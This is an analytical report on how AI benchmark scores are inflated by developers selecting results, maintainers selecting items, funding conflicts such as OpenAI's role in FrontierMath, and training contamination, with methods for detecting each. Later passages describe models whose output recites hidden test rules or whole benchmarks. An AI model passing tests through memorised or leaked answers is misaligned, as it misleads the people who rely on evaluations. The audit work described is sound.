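| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Altogether, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors, more than four times the cautious estimate. Epoch AI repaired most of them instead of deleting them, which limits how much removals could bias the benchmark. The risk is greater for Tier 4, which lost 14% of its problems.

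The correction seems to have had mainly the same effect as making the benchmark easier. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the new Tier 4. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems in the old Tier 4 had been marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% by solving the problems properly.

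An earlier and much smaller correction had more uneven effects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found faults in two Tier 4 problems that affected existing scores. The first problem had a grading fault, so Epoch AI re-graded the old answers and found that five entries had been right: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings. The second problem was itself wrong, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran it for every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved it.

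All the gains went to models from OpenAI. Each problem was worth about two percentage points because the private Tier 4 set has 48 problems, so two of the entries gained about four points each. This does not show favouritism, because strong models are the most likely to have been right when the grader was wrong, and Epoch AI re-ran the second problem for every model above the threshold, regardless of developer.

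The 10% threshold let earlier results influence which models Epoch AI retested. A weaker model might have solved the corrected problem and gained two points, but Epoch AI did not test it. Limiting the retests to save costs is understandable, and it probably did not affect the top of the ranking. Readers can judge this for themselves because Epoch AI published the threshold and named the models that gained.

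#### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified started from o3's failures. It covered 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 had tests that required details of one particular solution, and 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

Together these make up about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve from the description, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the leading models had little left to gain from better programming.

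Models could still benefit from what they had memorized in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, involving the Django software, required the program to accept a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a particular version of Django. A model not trained on Django's later history would have had little chance of guessing the name.

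Deleting the faulty problems could therefore have changed the ranking. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems, but one solves 31 of the 82 faulty ones from memory and the other solves none of them. Without those 82, their scores would change from a tie at 80% to 88.3% for the first model and 95.7% for the second. The new ranking would be fairer because it would exclude those memorized solutions, but memory could still affect the remaining problems, and OpenAI had not reviewed the 362 problems outside its sample.

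Deleting questions that one model failed can bias the results in that model's favor. OpenAI avoided this by dropping the benchmark instead of repairing it, so there was no revised set of questions on which o3 or its successors could score higher. The published scores remain unchanged, and readers who use them have to account for the benchmark's faults themselves.

OpenAI's later review of SWE-Bench Pro looked for errors in both directions. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken.

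Some of these faults had raised scores instead of lowering them. The engineers' most common complaint, made about 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The agents found this fault in only 4.1%. A corrected version would have to remove undeserved successes as well as undeserved failures, and the gap between the two reviews shows how much the choice of reviewer could affect which items stay. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro based on these reviews.

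## Why developers and maintainers have reasons to select

A high score can bring a developer customers, investment and prestige, which seems to give developers a reason to hide low scores, but a well-known argument in economics implies that hiding them should not work. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, present versions of this argument about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

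### Why silence should give a bad score away

Suppose many developers each test one model on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely, and readers know that all the developers ran the test. If readers assumed that a silent developer had scored 50, every developer with more than 50 would publish. Readers would then infer that silent developers had scored below 50, or 25 on average, so developers with more than 25 would publish too. Repeating the step lowers the average for silent developers to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a developer that scored zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

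This reasoning needs four premises, and benchmark scores meet them unevenly.

| Premise | How far it holds for benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Readers know that the test took place | Yes on a leaderboard that publishes every result, no for private runs |
| Readers can verify a published score | Often, if the items, the model and the test settings are public |
| Readers treat silence with suspicion | Specialists may, but many customers do not know which benchmarks are missing |
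| Publishing is free | Nearly, though a score can reveal a weakness to rivals |

If publishing has only a small downside for developers, only low scores stay hidden. Suppose the downside is equivalent to losing c points in readers' estimation. A developer with score t then gets t − c by publishing and the average of the hidden scores, t/2, by staying silent. These are equal at t = 2c, so a five-point downside would hide only the scores below 10.

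Trusting readers do more damage. Suppose half of all readers assume that a silent developer is average, the other half reason correctly, and the developer cares about the average opinion. It will then withhold any score below the t that solves

t = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2,

which is about 33. If every reader is trusting, developers withhold everything below 50.

### When readers do not know whether a test took place

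Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the premise that outsiders know whether a company has news, so in that model they cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or none at all.

Let p be the chance that a developer has a result, and let t be the score below which developers withhold. A silent developer either has no result, in which case its model would score 50 on average, or is hiding one that averages t/2. A developer with a score of exactly t must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so readers' estimate of a silent developer must equal t:

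[(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t/100] = t.

The solution is

t = 100√(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a result exists | Developers withhold scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

In this model, developers hide about a quarter of their results even when readers are 90% sure that they ran the test. The readers are fully sceptical and their estimates are right on average, but they misjudge individual developers. When readers are 50% sure that a developer ran the test, they respond to silence by estimating its score at 41. That is too low for a developer that never ran the test, which they would otherwise put at 50, and too high for one that scored 5 and said nothing.

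For AI benchmarks, p depends mostly on how famous the test is. Readers can assume that a leading developer has run its model on the best-known benchmarks, so a missing score there looks bad, while a missing score on a new or obscure benchmark raises little suspicion. OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam, 7.8 points behind a rival's, is consistent with this pattern, but equally consistent with candour.

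When a developer tests several versions privately, readers of the published score do not know how many other tests it ran. Outsiders can check a score by repeating the test, but they have no similar way to check that there were no other runs. A developer that ran only one test would like to prove it, and on Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning, that proof would force every other developer to disclose its additional tests. Without proof, an honest claim to have run one test looks the same as a dishonest one, so it puts no pressure on other developers to disclose.

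### Why hiding the number of runs does the harm

Selection need not mislead readers who know about it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of random results. Which are more informative depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, selection helps a reader who knows the size of the pool, because the highest of several scores varies less than a single score. If the errors are occasionally very large, selection can make the published results less informative.

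In the earlier example of 500 items and 70% true accuracy, the best of ten independent scores is 3.2 points too high on average. But the best score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with about 2.05 for a single score. A reader who knows that there were ten versions can subtract 3.2 points and get a better estimate than a single test would give.

| What the developer published | What the reader believes | Typical error of the reader's estimate |
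|---|---|---|
| One score from one test | One test | 2.1 points |
| The best of ten | The best of ten | 1.2 points |
| One score or the best of ten | Either, with equal chances | 2.3 points |
| The best of ten | One test | 3.4 points |

In the third row, the best the reader can do is subtract half of 3.2 points, which is wrong either way. Concealing the number of versions therefore makes the best of ten scores less useful than the score from one ordinary test, even though the best score contains more information. Publishing all ten scores would be better still, since their average has a standard error of only 0.6 points.

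The concealment also hurts honest developers. If readers expect everyone to publish the best of ten, they will subtract 3.2 points from every score, including that of a developer that tested once. That developer can avoid the penalty only by testing ten versions too. All developers can then end up paying for extra tests that give none of them an advantage.

### What maintainers gain from easy, tilted and hard items

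Maintainers usually have less at stake in any one model's score, and their motives vary. Easier items produce higher scores, which can please a sponsor or make a field appear to be progressing. Items that favor one model can please a sponsor who backs it. In the earlier example, swapping 25 of 500 items gave one model a 10-point lead over an equally capable model. Wohnig and colleagues note that designers under pressure to produce impressive results may tilt a benchmark unintentionally. For instance, a maintainer who builds a benchmark to demonstrate a new method may think first of problems that the method handles well.

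The case for hard items is at least as strong. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how much an item helps to distinguish between leading models. They write its discriminating power as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is the extent to which developers or their models can already predict the item. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item is most useful when its difficulty matches the best models' ability. As c rises, easy items stop separating the models, and the benchmark loses its value. A maintainer who wants people to use a benchmark for years therefore has reason to include items that today's models fail.

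Hard items are also expensive, because few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The premium professionals earned over their usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This gives maintainers a financial reason to find hard items with a panel filter instead of paying for more experts.

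A hard benchmark can also benefit its sponsor. When every existing model scores close to zero, the first one to do better stands out far more than it would on an easy test. A developer that expects its next model to be much stronger would benefit from a very hard benchmark, even if nobody chose questions to favor that model.

There is little direct evidence about what maintainers think. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, most of whom worked in industry. One, with more than ten years' experience, said companies developed and publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign" and thought a good score mainly let a company call its product safe. Another worried that such benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety, but blamed poor quality rather than motives. The participants in industry based their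 own safety decisions on user feedback, usage logs and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, rather than on published benchmarks.

If companies publish one kind of test and make decisions with another, the published tests may well serve partly as publicity. But this is the impression of one of five interviewees, recruited through social media and the researchers' own contacts. The interviews were mostly about how benchmarks go out of date, and no finding concerns a maintainer who chose items to favour a model.

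### What holds maintainers back

Reputation is the most obvious restraint on cherry-picking, since few people will use a benchmark they think is rigged. For example, Epoch AI states that the developer xAI paid it to test the model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results "regardless of performance". It then published a score of 2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and disclosed that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems and may have lowered the score slightly. An evaluator that wanted to please a paying customer could have used those errors as a reason to delay publication.

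Reputation discourages biased selection only if somebody notices the bias. A biased selection can look normal to anyone who doesn't have the rejected items, and maintainers may also hear little from users. One benchmark builder whom Li and colleagues interviewed had published a benchmark and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any developer had adopted it.

Competition between benchmarks can also help. If one test ranks a model first and five similar tests rank it fourth, readers will start to question the test that ranked it first. But Esposito and Zhang argue that the market will supply too few good benchmarks, because a maintainer pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit. A maintainer that receives a fifth of the benefit will stop investing when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit. Competing benchmarks may also share a bias,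 for example if their maintainers all filter items with the same well-known models.

Scientific norms encourage maintainers to declare their interests and describe their methods. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten unpublished research mathematics questions in *First Proof* as a trial for a future benchmark. They received no funding for designing or running the project, and none of them worked for or advised AI companies during that time.

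Although independent, Abouzaid and colleagues still had an opportunity to select questions. They first tried about 20 on models from Google and OpenAI, partly to find the boundary between what the models could and could not solve. Their stated criteria for the final ten did not include whether a model had answered correctly, but two depended on the models' output. They dropped a question if a model found an existing answer that they had not known about, or if no one-page statement was enough for the models to interpret it correctly. The paper lists these criteria, so readers can take them into account, but readers can't tell whether knowing which questions the models had failed also influenced the choice.

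### Three kinds of evidence

People who allege cherry-picking often don't distinguish between opportunity, conflict of interest and actual selection. Somebody has the opportunity if they could select results or items without readers knowing, and a conflict of interest if they would gain from doing so. Neither shows that selection took place, and nearly every developer has both, so they do little to identify the developers that select.

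Showing that selection was deliberate requires evidence about the decision itself, such as an internal record or an account from someone who was there. Meta's 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena are evidence that it had the opportunity to select, but the evidence that it did so deliberately is LeCun's statement that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Such evidence is rare. Even *The Benchmark Trap*, which is harshly critical of AI companies, concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is "hard, if not impossible" to prove.

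### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark that it then used to promote its own model. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

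Under the contract, Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. It then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

#### What the contributors knew

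The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the questions from leaking. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work or that it would receive the answers. Epoch AI told some that a laboratory was involved but did not name it.

OpenAI's contract only partly explains the late disclosure of its funding to Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's own account, the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch AI was responsible for not telling all of them. In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure of the funding.

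*The Benchmark Trap* describes this as an agreement between OpenAI and Epoch AI to keep their partnership secret until the release of o3. According to Epoch AI, however, OpenAI could veto disclosure, and Epoch AI had asked it to lift the restriction before the benchmark's launch. Epoch AI had still accepted the contract that gave OpenAI this veto.

#### The promise not to train

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3, but OpenAI had not answered when Fortune published the story.

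Even if OpenAI kept its promise perfectly, that would only prevent contamination. OpenAI could still test as many versions of a model as it liked on the problems and announce the best score. Its competitors could not do this in private because they did not have the problems. This is strong evidence that OpenAI had an opportunity to select results, and the commercial value of a high score adds a conflict of interest.

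Epoch AI's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. It was still finalising that set when it published its clarification, after OpenAI had announced o3's score, so nobody could have used the set to check the score when it was announced.

#### The o3 score

At the launch of o3 in December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the model could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath with aggressive computing settings, while "all offerings out there" scored below 2%. Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). According to an article carried by BusinessGhana, the released model scored about 10%, which matched a lower figure that OpenAI had also included in its December results, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

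Epoch AI says the gap may exist because OpenAI used better surrounding software, allowed more computing, or tested on a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from an early version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI used 290 from a later one.

Best-of-N selection cannot explain much of the gap. If a model truly solves 10% of such problems, its score on 180 of them has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so even the best of 50 equally good versions would score only about 15% on average. Different test settings, a different model or different problems must account for most of the rest. Contamination could have contributed, but the two scores are not specific evidence of it.

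The comparison in the announcement was still selective. Chen mentioned the heavy computing, so careful listeners knew that the setting was unusual. But OpenAI compared its most favourable result with those of models that people could already use, which gave o3 a lead of more than 12 to one. With Epoch AI's figure for the released model, the lead would have been about five to one.

The April result also bears on whether OpenAI's money influenced Epoch AI, the benchmark's maintainer. Epoch AI published a score less than half as high as the one OpenAI had advertised. Its independent test corrected the impression its sponsor had given, although *The Benchmark Trap* argues that such deals invalidate "the very idea of AI evaluation". The correction came four months after the publicity.

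#### Scores on the held-out problems

If OpenAI had trained on the problems it has, its models should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI's later reports make that comparison possible. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and has not seen the questions or answers for the other 20.

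The next table combines that report with Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The GPT-5 Pro figures count every problem it solved in either of two runs.

| Model | Part | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
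| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Training on the other problems would produce the opposite result. The held-out problems may be easier. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The three models' results are not independent evidence, since related models tend to solve the same problems.

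On Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the opposite direction, but Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so a five-point advantage from access to the solutions could easily go undetected.

These results are good evidence against a large benefit from access, at least for the models of late 2025 and 2026. They are not direct evidence about o3, which came earlier. They also don't rule out that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions, because a version that is better at mathematics in general would do better on both sets.

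#### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and commits to offering that access uniformly and giving no organisation exclusive rights. Developers still help pay for the benchmark, but none can buy an advantage unavailable to the others.

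Epoch AI's other income has also grown. Its published donor list records $22.7 million in general support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and an earlier $70,000 specifically for improving FrontierMath. An organisation with that much philanthropic money can more easily afford to lose a developer's business.

### Arena's paying customers

Epoch AI's conflict of interest came mainly from one commission, but Arena's is ongoing because it sells services to the kind of companies whose models its public leaderboard ranks. Arena began as an academic project and became a company in 2025. That September, it announced a paid evaluation service for businesses, including AI developers. In January 2026, it said customers were using the service at a rate of more than $30 million a year.

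Arena also depends on developers for new models, which are partly why people visit the site. Developers decide whether to supply these models before release. If a ranking annoyed a major developer, Arena could lose both a customer and pre-release access to that developer's models.

However, customers pay for Arena's evaluations because they trust its method, and evidence that a provider had bought its ranking could destroy that trust. When Arena became a company, it promised that its leaderboard would not favour any provider. Because the ratings come from visitors' votes, Arena could not raise a model's score directly without falsifying its data. It has more freedom over how often each model appears and how many private versions it tests.

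Revenue from Arena's paid service cannot explain Meta's 27 private versions, because the search that found them ended in March 2025, about six months before Arena announced the service. A list of customers with the number of versions each has had tested would help to show whether paying customers now receive more private tests than others.

### Models of evaluator capture

Economists call it capture when an organisation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to judge. Two studies from 2026 model how this might happen to benchmark maintainers.

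Esposito and Zhang start with the weight that a benchmark gives to each item. If a developer i spends effort ℓ on influencing the design, the weight of item j becomes

ω_j = ω_j⁰ + λ × ℓ × a_ij,

where ω_j⁰ is the weight without any influence, λ is how easily the maintainer gives way, and a_ij shows whether the item suits that developer's model. The developer receives a reward that rises with its score and pays for its effort. Esposito and Zhang show that the return to influence rises with the rewards attached to the score and with λ. Choosing items is the special case in which every weight is either zero or one.

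The result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The maintainer has no goals, so it cannot weigh its reputation against a sponsor's money, and nobody detects or punishes influence. The model also includes only one developer at a time. If two developers with opposite strengths both tried to influence the benchmark, their efforts would offset each other, and the benchmark would be biased only to the extent that one outspent the other. The study's pay data support its claims about the cost of hard items but do not measure influence.

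Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a more complex simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. It runs for 40 monthly rounds and includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. The researchers name Arena and Scale AI's leaderboards as real examples of the conflict they have in mind.

In the capture condition, the evaluator becomes a company that charges developers for each submission and counts only their best result. Developers can make up to 12 submissions a round, or ten in the version run by language models. Those that pay also get early information about how new benchmarks will weight different skills, which closes 70% of the gap between their beliefs and the true weights. Two developers with rich parent companies have the largest submission budgets, and two independent ones have none. These numbers are assumptions of the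 simulation, not measurements of Arena's business.

Dave and colleagues compared this condition with an ordinary evaluator in two setups, one where fixed rules made every decision and one where language models played the developers, the investors and the regulator. The main outcome was market concentration, measured as the sum of the developers' squared market shares, where 1 means a monopoly.

| Setup | Runs per condition | Change in concentration under capture |
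|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 30 | +0.041 |
| Language models | 2 | −0.029 |

With capture, the market was more concentrated in one setup and less concentrated in the other. The first result would arise by chance about one time in five, and two runs are too few to establish the second. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. The simulation therefore does not show whether selling submissions would entrench the largest developers or help their challengers.

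Capture also widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction in both language-model runs, by about 0.01 on average. A wider gap is expected because extra submissions in the simulation raise a developer's score without improving its model. But two runs would agree in direction half the time even if capture had no effect.

Dave and colleagues also outline, but have not run, a version of their simulation in which a developer that helps fund a benchmark learns before its rivals how the benchmark weights different skills. They cite OpenAI's role in FrontierMath as the real-world case.

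## What can be detected after the results are out

Readers who know that a developer or maintainer had the opportunity and a reason to select results still have to decide how far to trust a published score. A sceptic can argue that they can never work this out from the score alone.

### The sceptical argument

Readers see only what the developer and the maintainer publish. A strong model tested once can lead to exactly the same publication as a weaker model tested many times, so readers cannot tell from the publication alone which of these happened.

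Readers cannot tell from a score and its standard error how many versions of a model the developer tested. Suppose a developer announces a score of 76% with a standard error of 2 points. If it tested one version, the best estimate of the model's true score is about 76%. If it tested 20 equally good versions and published the highest score, luck adds about 3.7 points on average, so the best estimate is about 72.3%.

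A published score is only weak evidence of whether a developer tested once or chose the best of many results. A model with a true score of 76% has about a 20% chance of scoring within half a point of 76% in a single test. If 20 versions each have a true score of 72.3%, their highest score has about a 37% chance of landing in that range, because the highest of 20 scores varies less than a single score. A score of about 76% is therefore nearly twice as likely if the developer chose the best of the 20 weaker versions as it is if the developer tested the stronger model once. But a reader who believed beforehand that four in five developers test only once should still put the odds at about two to one that this developer did.

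The same reasoning applies to items. In the earlier example of a tilted benchmark, model A led by 10 points on the 500 published items, although the two models were equally good on the full pool. If A had been 10 points better on the full pool, a random draw could have produced the same 500 items and answers. Even a reader with every published item and answer could not tell whether the items had been chosen to favor A.

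Wohnig and colleagues write that when a benchmark's items are secret and its maintainer is not transparent about how they are selected, "it is unclear whether reported gains reflect true capability" or favourable curation. Secrecy protects a benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the choice of items.

A published score still has some value. With a standard error of 2 points, a developer would have to test about two million versions of a model to raise its score from 66% to 76% by luck alone. Choosing items that favor one model has no comparable limit, because a maintainer with a large enough pool of candidate questions could produce almost any gap between two models.

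### What further tests would show

The argument applies only to the published record, so it becomes weaker when somebody adds to that record. The next table shows the score to expect from three kinds of further test, all with standard settings, after a developer has published a score of 76%. The sizes of the last three effects are invented for illustration.

| How the 76% came about | Same items again | New items matched to the published ones | New items collected without selection |
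|---|---|---|---|
| One test of one version | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Best of 20, where the luck lay in how each run went | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Best of 20, where the luck lay in which items suited the version | 76% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Favourable settings worth 5 points | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Training on the published items, worth 10 points | 76% | 66% | 66% |
| Items tilted towards the model by 10 points | 76% | 76% | 66% |

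Repeating a test on the same items removes only the luck that came from randomness between runs. A version that happened to suit the published items will suit them again. If both kinds of luck contributed equally, the repeat should score about 74.1%, halfway between the published score and the true one.

A new test must also be precise. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model's true score is 76% or 72.3%, and picks whichever is closer to the new test's result. If that test also has a standard error of 2 points, the reader will be wrong about 18% of the time. Using four times as many items would cut this to about 3%.

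### New items of matched difficulty

Two studies from 2024 tested older language models on new questions written to resemble a public benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such set, GSM1k. Researchers at the data company Scale AI modelled it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

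Human writers wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, aiming for the same mix of short and long solutions as GSM8K. Reviewers discarded problems on which a second solver reached a different answer or that failed a quality check. The researchers then dropped more problems to match the sizes of the answers to GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

Several checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k were about equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k in 15 minutes. Two language models trained mostly on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

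Among newer models, the largest drops from GSM8K to the new problems in GSM1k were 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, fell by 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

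Best-of-N selection could explain only a small part of an 8-point drop. GSM8K's test has 1,319 problems, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Picking the best of 20 equally good versions would add about 2 points. Contamination is a more likely cause of the larger drops. Scores tended to drop further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

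Zhang and colleagues doubt that contamination fully explains the drops in score, because some models with large drops showed little sign of having seen the problems. They suggest that developers may have trained on similar material, or used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of the model to release. A drop on new problems shows that the old score was too high, but does not identify the cause.

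#### A stricter test of matching

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for new items. The items had to form a "retro-holdout", a set written after a benchmark's release that could pass for a random part of the original. They built one for a section of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The new questions had to pass four tests of similarity to the old ones. Three models that predate TruthfulQA's release each scored within 3.3 points on the two sets. People asked to pick the new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, slightly below chance. A classifier trained to separate the sets was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A comparison of the questions' meanings also found no significant difference.

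Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models and found gaps of up to 16 percentage points. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points higher on the public questions, GPT-4 11.1 points higher, and Mistral 7B 8.5 points higher.

Passing the four tests doesn't establish that the two sets are equally difficult, because an imprecise test is easy to pass. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference was 7 to 8 points, so a moderate difference in difficulty could have gone unnoticed. Weak models can also score about the same on two sets when stronger models would not. These doubts matter more for Mistral's gap than for a 16-point gap.

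Zhang and colleagues found little inflation in leading models, while Haimes and colleagues found it in both GPT and Claude models. Both findings can be right, since a model may have been trained on one benchmark's questions but not another's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends auditing each model separately instead of applying one average correction. It also warns that a small gap with a wide margin of error establishes little.

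Matching new items to the old ones is less useful for detecting selection by the maintainer, because Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that their method copies any bias in the original benchmark. They had to leave out the part of TruthfulQA that its maintainers had filtered with a version of GPT-3, because that version was no longer available to repeat the filtering.

### Newer audits

#### Reworded questions

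Rewording an old question takes less work than writing a new one, but it is a much weaker test of whether a model was trained on the old question, because that training also raises accuracy on rewordings. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 benchmark questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, compared with questions that had not leaked.

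A model that has learned the answer to a question can often still use it when the wording changes. An audit that compares scores on the old and new wording would therefore find a gap of only about 6 points and miss roughly three quarters of the benefit from the leak (with a 95% interval from half to slightly more than all of it).

Opoku and Banahene also audited five open models on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. They found no sign that familiar wording had helped. But their rule for declaring a problem is so cautious that it would catch a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. The wider estimates are more useful because they limit any advantage from wording to about five points for four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

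Rewording questions can also create a score gap when none of them have leaked. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 analysis by Xiao and Cheng, in which clean models did about 21 points worse on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense test. An auditor without clean models for comparison could easily mistake that drop for contamination.

#### Changed coding tasks

In 2026, Lo and Lo introduced MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark at the centre of the September 2026 coding claims. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on both the original and the changed tasks.

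| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

The scores dropped so much that the original results are a poor guide to performance on slightly different tasks. The drops are weaker evidence that developers tuned their models to DeepSWE, because the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The scores of two models from different companies fell by similar amounts, which is consistent with either explanation. The comparison is more useful for ranking the models, and Kimi stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5.

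#### Evidence from the model's own output

Sometimes a model's output shows that it has seen a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined Terminal-Bench 4.0, which scores command-line work with hidden tests. In nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while working included a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, and the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test would check.

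The evidence is stronger for some base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet prepared for use as assistants. After answering a question from HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next problems in the test and their solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original, although none of this text was in its input. Across many prompts, it reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark this way.

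To see how much such leaks could matter, the study recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong.

| Base model | Ordinary average | Average with recited items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The lower figure is too harsh an estimate of its ability, because the model might have solved some of the recited problems without having seen them. The figure also doesn't correct for any benefit from test items that the model does not recite word for word. Still, ERNIE's 5-point lead is poor evidence that it is the best of the four.

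#### Held-out items

A maintainer can keep some items private from the start, ideally chosen at random, instead of writing matched items later. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 private ones. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items, so those items are probably harder. Contamination could therefore raise a future model's public score by nearly four points without pushing it above the private score.

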